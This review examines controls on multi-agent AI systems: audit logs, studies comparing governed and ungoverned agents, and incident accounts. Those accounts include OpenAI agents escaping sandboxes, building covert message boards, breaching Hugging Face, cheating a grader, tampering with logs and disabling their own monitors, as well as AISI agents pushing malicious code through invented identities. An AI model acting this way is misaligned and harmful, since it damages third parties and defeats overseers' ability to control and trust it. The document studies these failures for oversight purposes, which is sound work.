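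Full records can contain patient files, customer details and passwords. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase old content and still verify the chain, because the chain covers fingerprints of the content and not the encrypted content. Erasing content protects privacy but makes later attribution harder. An investigator could confirm that the stock agent had sent a message but could not read the quantity in it. Before a company erases the inputs to an action, it has to decide how long it may need to be able to explain that action.

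Reading the entries is harder than storing them. If 200 agents each act every ten seconds, they produce 1,728,000 entries a day. If each entry adds 512 bytes, the total is under a gigabyte, though storing full inputs would take far more. Reading every entry, at 20 seconds each, would take 9,600 hours. Models can read some of them, and structured fields let people search for the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic records for actions that a particular rule had evaluated and for chains of delegation. Queries on the structured fields returned only relevant entries. With a plain text search, about one result in 77 was relevant for the rules and one in 13 for delegation. People have to suspect something before they can search for it, so search complements a monitor but doesn't replace one.

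### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. It applies from the same postponed dates as Article 14's human oversight duty. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. A company could therefore log events automatically and still be unable to show that a person approved every external email.

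Technical standards may fill in some of the detail, but the international and European standards on AI logging were still awaiting approval in September 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also has drafts under way. *AUDITA* (2026) describes one draft for hash-chained agent records, which its drafters relate to the Act's logging article. Another draft, on agent authorisation, requires tamper-evident records and lists seven minimum fields. Zhao notes that these fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A hospital that kept only the minimum could show that its purchasing agent had placed an order, but not that the order was for 2,000 boxes.

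## Tests that compare governed and ungoverned groups of agents

To find out whether controls keep agents from breaking rules, researchers have to run the same group of agents with and without them. An audit trail might show that no agent broke a rule last month, but the agents might have behaved just as well without the controls.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives the same models the same task under at least three conditions. The ungoverned condition has no controls and shows how often the agents fail by themselves. In the prompt-only condition, a rule appears only in the agents' instructions. In the enforced condition, software acts when an agent breaks the rule.

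A high compliance rate is weak evidence that governance works without an ungoverned group for comparison. Joshi, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Governance of Autonomous AI Agents*, report compliance above 99% in simulated fleets of up to 1,000 agents. That rate could reflect good controls or agents that would have complied anyway. The prompt-only condition also matters because a clearer prompt may be all a company needs.

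The test also has to measure both useful work and harm. Ideally, the measure of harm differs from the signal that triggers the control, because agents may learn to avoid the signal while doing the same damage.

Two reasonable measures of harm can disagree. *Colosseum* (2026) describes tests of 19 models for unprompted collusion on cooperative tasks. The agents' actions showed a collusive advantage for 11 of the models, but a judge model's collusion score rose by a point or more for only two. Some of those 11 results may be due to chance, since any gain above zero counted, but a test using only the judge could have missed most of the collusion.

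Finding out which control matters requires switching off one at a time. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), on software for electricity control rooms, has a sensible design for this. The researchers disable a single control, such as the approval gate, and run the tasks it should affect. In another comparison, they keep the governance layer but replace the language model with a simple rule-based program to find out how much the model contributes.

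### Two firms in a simulated market

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a test with all three conditions. It used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose quantities and total supply sets the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products, A and B. Every round, the agents see a history of prices, market shares and profits, and each chooses how much of A and B to make. The agents have instructions to maximise their own firm's long-run profit and can't message each other.

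The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can each make two products, A and B. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total supply. One firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. When the firms compete, each makes some of both products. If each makes only the product that is cheaper for it to make, both earn more and customers pay more.

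Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues grade each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The tier combines concentration (how far one firm dominates a product) and specialisation (how unevenly a firm splits its output between the products), both measured relative to their levels under competition. A run is severe if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level.

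The table works through four cases using Lin and colleagues' figures. These are calculations, not results from the experiment.

| What the firms do | Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 46.7, 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| Divide the market | 60, 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Divide it but overproduce | 80, 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
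| Both restrict output evenly | 30, 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

The tier therefore measures how the firms split the market, which is not the same as what customers pay.

### The governance graph, the Oracle and the Controller

In the enforced condition, a public file called the governance graph lists the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active, can move to warned, fined and suspended, and can return to active.

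A program called the Oracle checks the evidence against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for four signals: firms that change output in the same direction at once, outputs that stay unusually similar for several rounds, high concentration, and specialisation. When the evidence crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case.

A second program, the Controller, applies the sanctions. It checks that the graph permits the move, carries it out and records it. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that improves for two rounds in a row earns a credit, which can lower its fine by one level. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Every round, both agents receive a notice listing each firm's status, the kinds of conduct being monitored and advice on how to recover.

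The design relies on deterrence. Dividing the market stops paying when

p × S ≥ gain,

where p is the chance of a sanction and S is its expected cost. In the table's second case, each firm gains $356 a round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so for a firm that considers only the current round, the chance of a fine has to be at least 57%. With a 75% fine, 26% is enough.

### What happened in 270 runs

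Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran each of these six pairings 15 times per condition, or 90 runs per condition.

| | Ungoverned | Prompt-only rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
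| Strong or severe (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prompt-only rule prohibited agents from coordinating, dividing markets or restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions. Its effect varied between models. The mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini and fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast, though with 15 runs each, either change could be due to chance. Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations.

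Deterrence alone didn't work, because agents usually broke the rules before they changed their behaviour. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination hadn't lasted long enough.

### How far the market result goes

Apart from the 12 suspensions, the layer didn't block any production decision. It made market division less profitable and left the agents to respond. This is good evidence that penalties can influence agents that are tasked with maximising profit and can see their profits every round. It is weaker evidence for other groups. Coding agents, for example, have no profit to lose, and fining one wouldn't restore a database it had deleted.

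The fines may not have caused the whole effect. The notices also told agents every round to diversify across products, while the prompt-only rule never changed in response to their conduct. No condition had notices without fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied individual parts of the layer while choosing its settings but didn't report the results.

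The measure of harm also overlaps with the signal that triggers the penalty, because concentration and specialisation count towards the tier and the Oracle uses the same two quantities to open cases. Agents could therefore lower their tier by making both products while still keeping output low, as in the last row of the table of cases. The Oracle might catch this, because it also checks for outputs that stay too similar, but the tier would be 0. Conversely, Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near the 80 and 5 split, which is tier 4 even though customers pay less than under competition.

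The published results show that enforcement reduced market division, but they don't include prices, so they don't show whether customers paid less. The 16% drop in profit doesn't show this either, because fines account for part of it.

The agents were arguably doing what their owners had asked, since a firm's owner benefits when its agent quietly divides the market with rivals. The harm falls on customers and on whoever runs the market. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a marketplace operator than to a company whose own agents are undermining its goals.

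Of the 90 enforced runs, 22 still ended in strong or severe collusion, including 5 that ended in severe collusion. If the runs are independent, the true rate of severe collusion could be between about 2% and 12%.

The team that tested the layer also designed it and chose its settings by trying several candidates in the same kind of market. They reduced the risk of a flattering result by fixing the settings before collecting the 270 runs. They acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors, and that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They call for tests with at least three firms and open communication between them.

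Adding firms to a market might reduce collusion even without a governance layer. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied agents that set prices instead of quantities. Collusion raised prices 22% above the competitive level when the agents were alike, but only 10% when some were less patient than others and 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competing models broke up the collusion, but varying model size didn't. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairing models from different companies made no reliable difference. Their 50% rate of severe collusion is probably too high a baseline for a market with many varied firms.

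### Corruption under three governance regimes

Another way to govern a group, besides penalties, is to change who holds authority in it. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (March 2026) simulated governments in which 21 to 28 agents acted as institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. They compared three structures: a "communist" one that concentrates executive power, a "socialist" one with an elected legislature and a formal role for labour organisations, and a "US federal" one that separates the branches of government and includes an audit office. These are stylised templates, so the comparison is not evidence about real countries.

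In each run, one model played every role. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read the transcript in segments and scored each segment for abuses such as bribery, favouritism and falsified records. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment's score passed a threshold. The table shows the share of runs with a failure, and each cell covers 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
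|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure mattered more than the choice of model, except that sufficiently capable models under weak constraints were corrupt whatever the structure. Structure did matter more for GPT-5 mini and Claude. Averaged over those two models, the failure rate ranges from 20% to 78% depending on the structure, while their own averages are 64% and 43%. But this doesn't hold if the two smallest Qwen models are included, because failure rates then range from about 53% to 84% across structures and from 43% to 97% across models.

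The exception for capable models is even weaker. It rests on Qwen3.5-4B, which reached 100% even on the strictest measure, severe corruption. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family, was severely corrupt in only half of its socialist runs, and Claude, surely the most capable of the six, had the lowest average failure rate. Capability is therefore unlikely to explain the 4B model's result.

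Counting a run as a failure after a single flagged segment also makes the rates sensitive to false alarms. If the 28,112 segments came from the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156 on average. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of innocent segments would then mark more than half of clean runs as failures. In a sample of 200 segments that people also labelled, the human majority rated as innocent about 18% of those the judge had marked as corrupt. A structure with more agents may also produce more text, and so more segments that could be flagged.

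The study had no ungoverned condition, so it can't show whether any of the structures is better than none. Vedanta and Kumaraguru say that light safeguards, such as a charter against bribes and collusion, reduced risk in some settings but didn't consistently prevent severe failures. They give no rates for this.

The study does give a reason to test a group's structure before trusting it. Claude's failure rate rose from 10% to 80% when only the institutions around it changed. Claude did worst under the federal structure, which had the most oversight bodies. The overseers may have missed the same problems as the agents they oversaw because both ran on the same model.

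### The Organizational Control Layer

The Organizational Control Layer (OCL) acts before a violation takes effect. In *Organizational Control Layer* (June 2026), Shi, Mo and colleagues tested it on an agent that sells goods to another agent. The seller must not accept less than $90, and the buyer can't pay more than $120. OCL intercepts each message the seller proposes, checks it against the rules, and approves, revises, blocks or escalates it. If the seller proposes $85, for example, OCL changes the offer to $90 and the negotiation continues.

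The buyers are hostile. A language model generated 50 of them from patterns in real bargaining. Some invent personal crises to get a lower price, some try to obtain the seller's bank details, and some waste time. Shi and colleagues ran all 50 under six conditions:

| Condition | Runs with a violation | Runs with any deal | Runs with a valid deal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 100% | 6% | 3.1 |
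| Rule in the prompt only | 98% | 100% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Price check only | 42% | 92% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Blocking by a standard monitor | 0% | 62% | 62% | 8.4 |
| OCL without revision | 0% | 60% | 60% | 8.5 |
| Full OCL | 0% | 94% | 94% | 3.1 |

The prompt made no meaningful difference, since the 94% and 98% results differ by only two runs. The zero violation counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the software enforces. The deal results are more useful. Blocking alone left about 40% of negotiations without a deal, mostly because a blocked seller kept trying until the rounds ran out. Revising the offers recovered nearly all of those deals.

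Revision works well here because software can easily calculate the nearest acceptable price. Correcting a misleading report or an email to the wrong person would be harder. In those cases a company may have to block the action and lose the work, or tell the agent why the action was rejected and let it try again, as FORGE does.

The number of attempts an agent gets can also change the result. Shi and colleagues compared OCL with ToolGuard, which can only allow or block, and gave the seller one retry after each refusal. Both systems prevented every violation, but ToolGuard blocked 71 of 74 proposals. With ToolGuard, 60% of negotiations ended in a valid deal, compared with 100% with OCL. The researchers say this doesn't make ToolGuard a worse system, because the comparison allowed so few retries.

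In a separate test with three models, OCL lowered the seller's average reward from 26.95 to 18.39 with GPT-5.4 and from 22.71 to 18.24 with Gemini 3.1, but raised it from 19.72 to 21.67 with Qwen 3.5. The reward is the profit above $90, minus a small charge for each round. Shi and colleagues argue that improper deals inflated the ungoverned rewards, which is plausible given that 88% of the ungoverned GPT-5.4 runs contained a violation. But they don't report how much of the lost reward came from legitimate deals, which an owner would want to know. They also acknowledge that the ungoverned seller did slightly better in some markets with thin margins.

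This mainly tests resistance to attack. Only the seller has controls, and every buyer is trying to exploit the seller, so the results don't show how OCL would handle cooperative agents that unintentionally spread a mistake. The buyers also don't adapt to the layer. A buyer that worked out the $90 limit could keep every offer at $90, a possibility Shi and colleagues mention but didn't test.

### Replications and related experiments

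No one appears to have independently replicated the market experiment, the corruption study or the OCL tests. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) comes closest, adapting the governance graph as one of eight conditions in a different market. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each make one of three goods and have to trade for the other two. An agent can gain by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing in return. The researchers added up to 16 hostile agents over the course of 200 rounds.

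Mediation performed best of the eight conditions. It lets agents hand a trade to a neutral program, and if both sides do so, the program can deliver both sets of goods or neither. This makes cheating impossible within that trade, whereas the governance graph punishes cheating afterwards. The most damaging attack that Ng and Shen developed against mediation reduced honest agents' gains by only 13.3%. The result favours preventing cheating over punishing it where software can carry out the whole transaction. It is consistent with the earlier experiment, because no neutral program could have executed the firms' production decisions without taking them over.

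*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports a partial null result from a test in which five agents share a fishery that collapses if they take too much. The agents can propose and vote on rules to fine an agent for overfishing, move resources between members or expel someone, and software enforces the result. When there was enough for everyone, self-governance raised the whole group's survival rate by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when harvesting could not support all five, since enforcement can prevent overuse but can't increase the supply.

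Giving one agent the power to enforce rules can also create new problems. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tests six families of models in a game where agents contribute to a common fund. The researchers added one institution at a time. A manager who could reward and punish got agents that had stopped contributing to start again. When the manager also received a salary, agents began to manoeuvre politically for the job. The group's influence could contain one defector but not two.

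### Removing one control at a time

Most comparisons test a whole layer at once, so a company can't tell which parts it needs. Some researchers have planned tests of individual parts but haven't completed them. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes how to disable permission filtering, validation and confirmation separately, but leaves the full study to future work. Vedanta and Kumaraguru also planned a grid of such tests, which they mark as not yet run.

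Qin and colleagues removed parts of their governance layer in tests on a simulated robot and found that each part did something the others couldn't replace. The complete layer intercepted about 97% of unauthorised actions. Interception fell to 51% without the check on which capabilities the robot may use, and to 57% without the policy check. Removing the component that monitors actions in progress eliminated detection during execution, and removing the recovery component cut successful recoveries from 93% to 31%.

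*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested four controls on an agent at a fictional Hong Kong investment firm. The agent had to email clients who had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of 415 contacts were eligible, and a manager kept demanding a bigger number. The controls were a written purpose repeated at every turn, restricted access to contacts, a running record of what the agent was authorised to do and what it did, and a check before each action. Any one of them was enough to prevent unlawful emails.

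That might mean the controls are good substitutes for each other, or the task was too easy to reveal differences between them. If each version had the study's usual 15 runs, zero breaches would still be compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 20%.

Voroshilov's results also suggest that prompt-only rules can work. With six messages of pressure, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when its prompt described the job vaguely, and in 4 of 15 when the prompt stated who was eligible. (The figure of 2 in 15 in the paper's abstract seems to come from a milder version with three messages.) This rule defined the task, whereas the rule in the Cournot market went against the agents' instruction to maximise profit. That difference may explain why only the first rule helped, though nobody has tested it directly.

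The agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs, even with the rule in its prompt. A test that counted only sent emails would have missed that the 11 runs without a breach came close to one.

None of the three main studies tested what happens when a control stops working. *PAVE* (2026) notes the same gap in the earlier simulations of rule-breaking it reviews, none of which examined compliance after enforcement was withdrawn partway through. The fined firms in the Cournot market might have kept competing after the fines ended, or gone straight back to dividing the market. Longer runs are technically possible, as *Emergence World* (2026) describes a 15-day simulation, though its purpose was to compare societies built from one model with societies that mixed models.

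### The studies compared

| Study | Failure tested | Control | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Two firms divide a market | Warnings, fines and suspensions | No control; prompt-only rule | Severe collusion in 5.6% of runs, against 50% and 44.4% | Harm measure overlaps with the penalty's trigger; no test of notices without fines |
| Vedanta and Kumaraguru | Corruption in simulated governments | Three structures of authority | Each other | Claude's failure rate ranged from 10% to 80% | No ungoverned condition; 8–12 runs per cell |
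| Shi and colleagues | Seller breaks rules under pressure from hostile buyers | Blocking and revising offers | No control; prompt-only rule; blocking alone | Valid deals in 94% of runs, against 6%, 2% and 60–62% | One governed agent; buyers don't adapt |
| Ng and Shen | Traders take goods without delivering | Seven mechanisms, including a governance graph | Communication alone | Mediation performed best | One model; a different failure from the Cournot market |
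| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | Group exhausts a fishery | Rules the agents make and software enforces | With and without self-governance | Survival up 22.5 points with ample fish; no advantage under fatal scarcity | Small simulated group |
| Qin and colleagues | Robot takes unauthorised actions | Layer with several components | One component removed at a time | Interception fell from 97% to 51% or 57% without either advance check | One simulated robot |
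| Voroshilov | Agent emails ineligible people | Four simple controls | Vague prompt; clear prompt; each control alone | Breaches in 13 of 15 runs with the vague prompt, 4 of 15 with the clear one and none with any control | One agent; 15 runs per condition |

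## What deployments and incidents show

Controlled comparisons leave out the people who have to act on an alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's software and staff had several chances to stop them, and public documents now show what happened at each one.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

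### What OpenAI expected of its controls

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting a software flaw. Each agent worked on its own task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through an internal package service, so they didn't need to contact public sites. OpenAI intended these limits to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and to keep each agent's network activity visible and attributable. Attribution was already weak because many research workloads used the same credential for the package service.

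General security monitoring checked the research environment for signs such as network scanning or unusual use of credentials. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they didn't run on these evaluations. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that block hacking requests. The evaluations also ran without the system prompts and action reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. That left on-call staff to interpret the security alerts and decide whether to stop a run.

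The agents got past the isolation and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

### The signals and the decisions

| Date | Signal | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unapproved message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
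| 27 June | Alert for network scanning | On-call responders | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Alert after agents had overloaded the package service | Incident responders | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
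| 19 July | Alert for unusual use of credentials | Security staff | Began stopping the evaluations, and linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Responders established that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Scanning may have looked normal in a hacking test, where agents doing their assigned task will also trigger alerts meant for intruders.

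Eight days later, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although an internal team and the on-call staff had both come across it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI missed the May sighting, which never reached the right people, and failed to act on the June alert, which did reach people who could have recommended a stop.

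Stopping that one run would probably not have been enough. The message board had started in training, when an agent left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file, and agents in other runs were using it by June. OpenAI would have had to keep the affected models away from the package service until it understood why they were using it this way.

### How the message board came back

On 5 July the responders found unauthorised accounts and changes that amounted to full control of the package service. They correctly treated this as a case of compromised software. They blocked the flaw they had found, removed the shared credential from new workloads and brought a clean copy of the service online early on 6 July. Rebuilding the service had the side effect of erasing the message board.

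Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, less than three days after the rebuild, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board in the same service. The model mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, had been trained while the first board existed. The repair closed one communication channel but didn't make the models less inclined to look for another.

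Parisel's method of mapping influence would have flagged the connection in advance, because it links two agents whenever one can write to a place the other reads. By that definition, the package service connected every agent that could write to it, even though OpenAI had placed each one in a separate sandbox. Removing write access would have broken the link regardless of what the agents intended.

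### Discovery and containment

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alert, about activity inside OpenAI, came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Staff linked this activity to the attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

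In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Stopping the models took longer, and although OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, it found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Control Room, the central stop system that OpenAI announced in November, should make such a search unnecessary for any job it tracks.

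### What the agents achieved

The agents undermined the test as well as attacking a third party. OpenAI wanted to measure whether its models could exploit software, but the agents looked for the answers instead. In a summary of the independent investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July.

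The agents carried on for days after they had the cheat because they misunderstood the scoring. Some had read a public description of ExploitGym, concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, and told the others on the message board. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so most of the agents involved already had all they needed, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. This was a shared error, like the one about the AI Village's contact list, but these agents could do much more damage while acting on it.

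Impossible tasks made the misconduct worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. A rule that ended a run after a fixed amount of effort might therefore have prevented some of the misconduct without detecting it, but it would also have cut short legitimate attempts at hard problems.

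A few agents declined to join after reading the board, and others acted to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had paused because an action looked unauthorised went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the other agent's message as permission. An approval gate outside the model would have accepted approval only from an authorised person.

### What OpenAI found in its own logs

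After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this conduct. The evidence was in OpenAI's records before July, but nobody had looked for it.

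Agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated grader. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify the record of tool calls, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. This supports keeping such logs where agents can't write to them.

OpenAI also tested some of the missing controls on the same material. Its action reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and agent software from its products, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show the effect of the prompt alone. OpenAI calls both experiments preliminary.

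The boldest of these claims is that OpenAI's current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor it used to review the logs. If the deployed monitors benefited from the same work, their success on this incident is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also received an alert two weeks before the breach, but staff investigated it and decided it did not justify stopping the run.

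### What has changed since July

The most useful change in the August rules may be that the most severe alerts should now lead to a pause by default, unless staff can rule out a real problem within half an hour. On 27 June, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Whether the new rule would have covered that alert depends on how OpenAI classifies network scanning during a hacking test. In August, OpenAI was still writing its escalation criteria, including who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

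A half-hour delay matters less in an attack that lasts for days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about 147 an hour if spread evenly over five days. At that rate, if OpenAI had detected the activity at the start and paused it an hour later, it would have prevented more than 99% of the actions.

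OpenAI has also removed the package service from the research environment and requires high-risk model code to run in stronger sandboxes. Two layers of network restrictions now surround these sandboxes, so a flaw in one layer should not open a route out. OpenAI is developing tools to test the barriers regularly with its own models.

Later events suggest that detection of agent misbehavior has improved more than the ability to stop it. California alleges that OpenAI took only minutes to detect the September run that reached an external chatbot, but the run did not stop automatically. In October the company disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Developers can reduce that risk by running the monitor under an account that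 the agents have no permission to change.

### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later in July and contained it much faster. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks, in which agents built on seven models attempted hacking challenges over 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and had turned off the model developers' filters against hacking.

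On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of traffic. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI declared an incident, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also suspended internal access to its most capable models.

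The hour is counted from the alert, but the agents had already been acting outside their task since 25 July. AISI says its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. In the meantime, people outside AISI limited the damage. One agent used invented identities to press a maintainer of the open-source project to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. Another person suspected a file was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

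AISI's staff had some advantages over OpenAI's. They were dealing with 122 runs of one exercise, and the first transcript they examined showed an attack on a named outside project. OpenAI had also made its own incident public a week earlier, which may have made a cautious response easier to justify. The two cases show how much time an organisation can save by stopping everything before it investigates, but given these advantages, they don't show that AISI had better monitoring.

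AISI reviewed every run, so it could also measure how often the problem occurred. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox, but they still had a shared place to write, as OpenAI's agents did.

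Some tasks were misconfigured, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is now adding network restrictions, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

### The Medicare portal

In a third case, the affected organisation waited much longer for notice. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and Services Australia received notice 84 days later, on 10 September, according to dates given by Infosecurity Magazine. The case also appears to be part of California's lawsuit, since IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists access to non-public data on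 Australian government websites in June among the state's allegations.

The two dates don't show whether OpenAI discovered the access late, or discovered it early and took weeks to confirm or report it. The first would be a failure of monitoring and the second of incident response. Either way, the portal's operator can't close the gap or check what the agent read until it knows that something happened. An organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days would no longer have the relevant ones on day 84.

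OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found evidence of a connection. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself, so prompt notice mattered less there than it would have in Australia.

### A survey of ordinary companies

All of these incidents involved AI developers or testers. For companies that only use agents, much of the evidence comes from surveys. In a vendor-commissioned survey from August 2026, 65% of 202 security leaders said they had seen agents act outside their intended scope. Only 32.7% used least-privilege access for agents, and 34.2% checked an agent's authority when it acted.

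These percentages can't establish that the missing controls caused the trouble. Since 65% and 32.7% add up to less than 100%, it is possible that no organisation with least-privilege access had seen an agent overstep, though it is also possible that all of them had. The same holds for checks at the moment of action. Some companies may have added controls because of an incident, and those with better monitoring will notice more incidents. "Out of scope" can also cover anything from opening the wrong folder to deleting a database.

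The survey is better evidence about adoption. If its respondents are typical, about two-thirds of organisations lack each of these basic controls. However, a vendor has a commercial interest in that finding, and security leaders who answer a survey about agents may have had more problems with them than those who don't answer.

### Why incident reports give a skewed picture

Incident reports describe the harmful actions that controls missed. Companies rarely publish the actions they blocked, so the reports alone can't show whether the controls worked. For example, if one company's controls block 990 of 1,000 harmful actions, and a second company has no controls but its agents attempt only 10, both companies have 10 harmful actions to report.

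The public also learns of only some of the misses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

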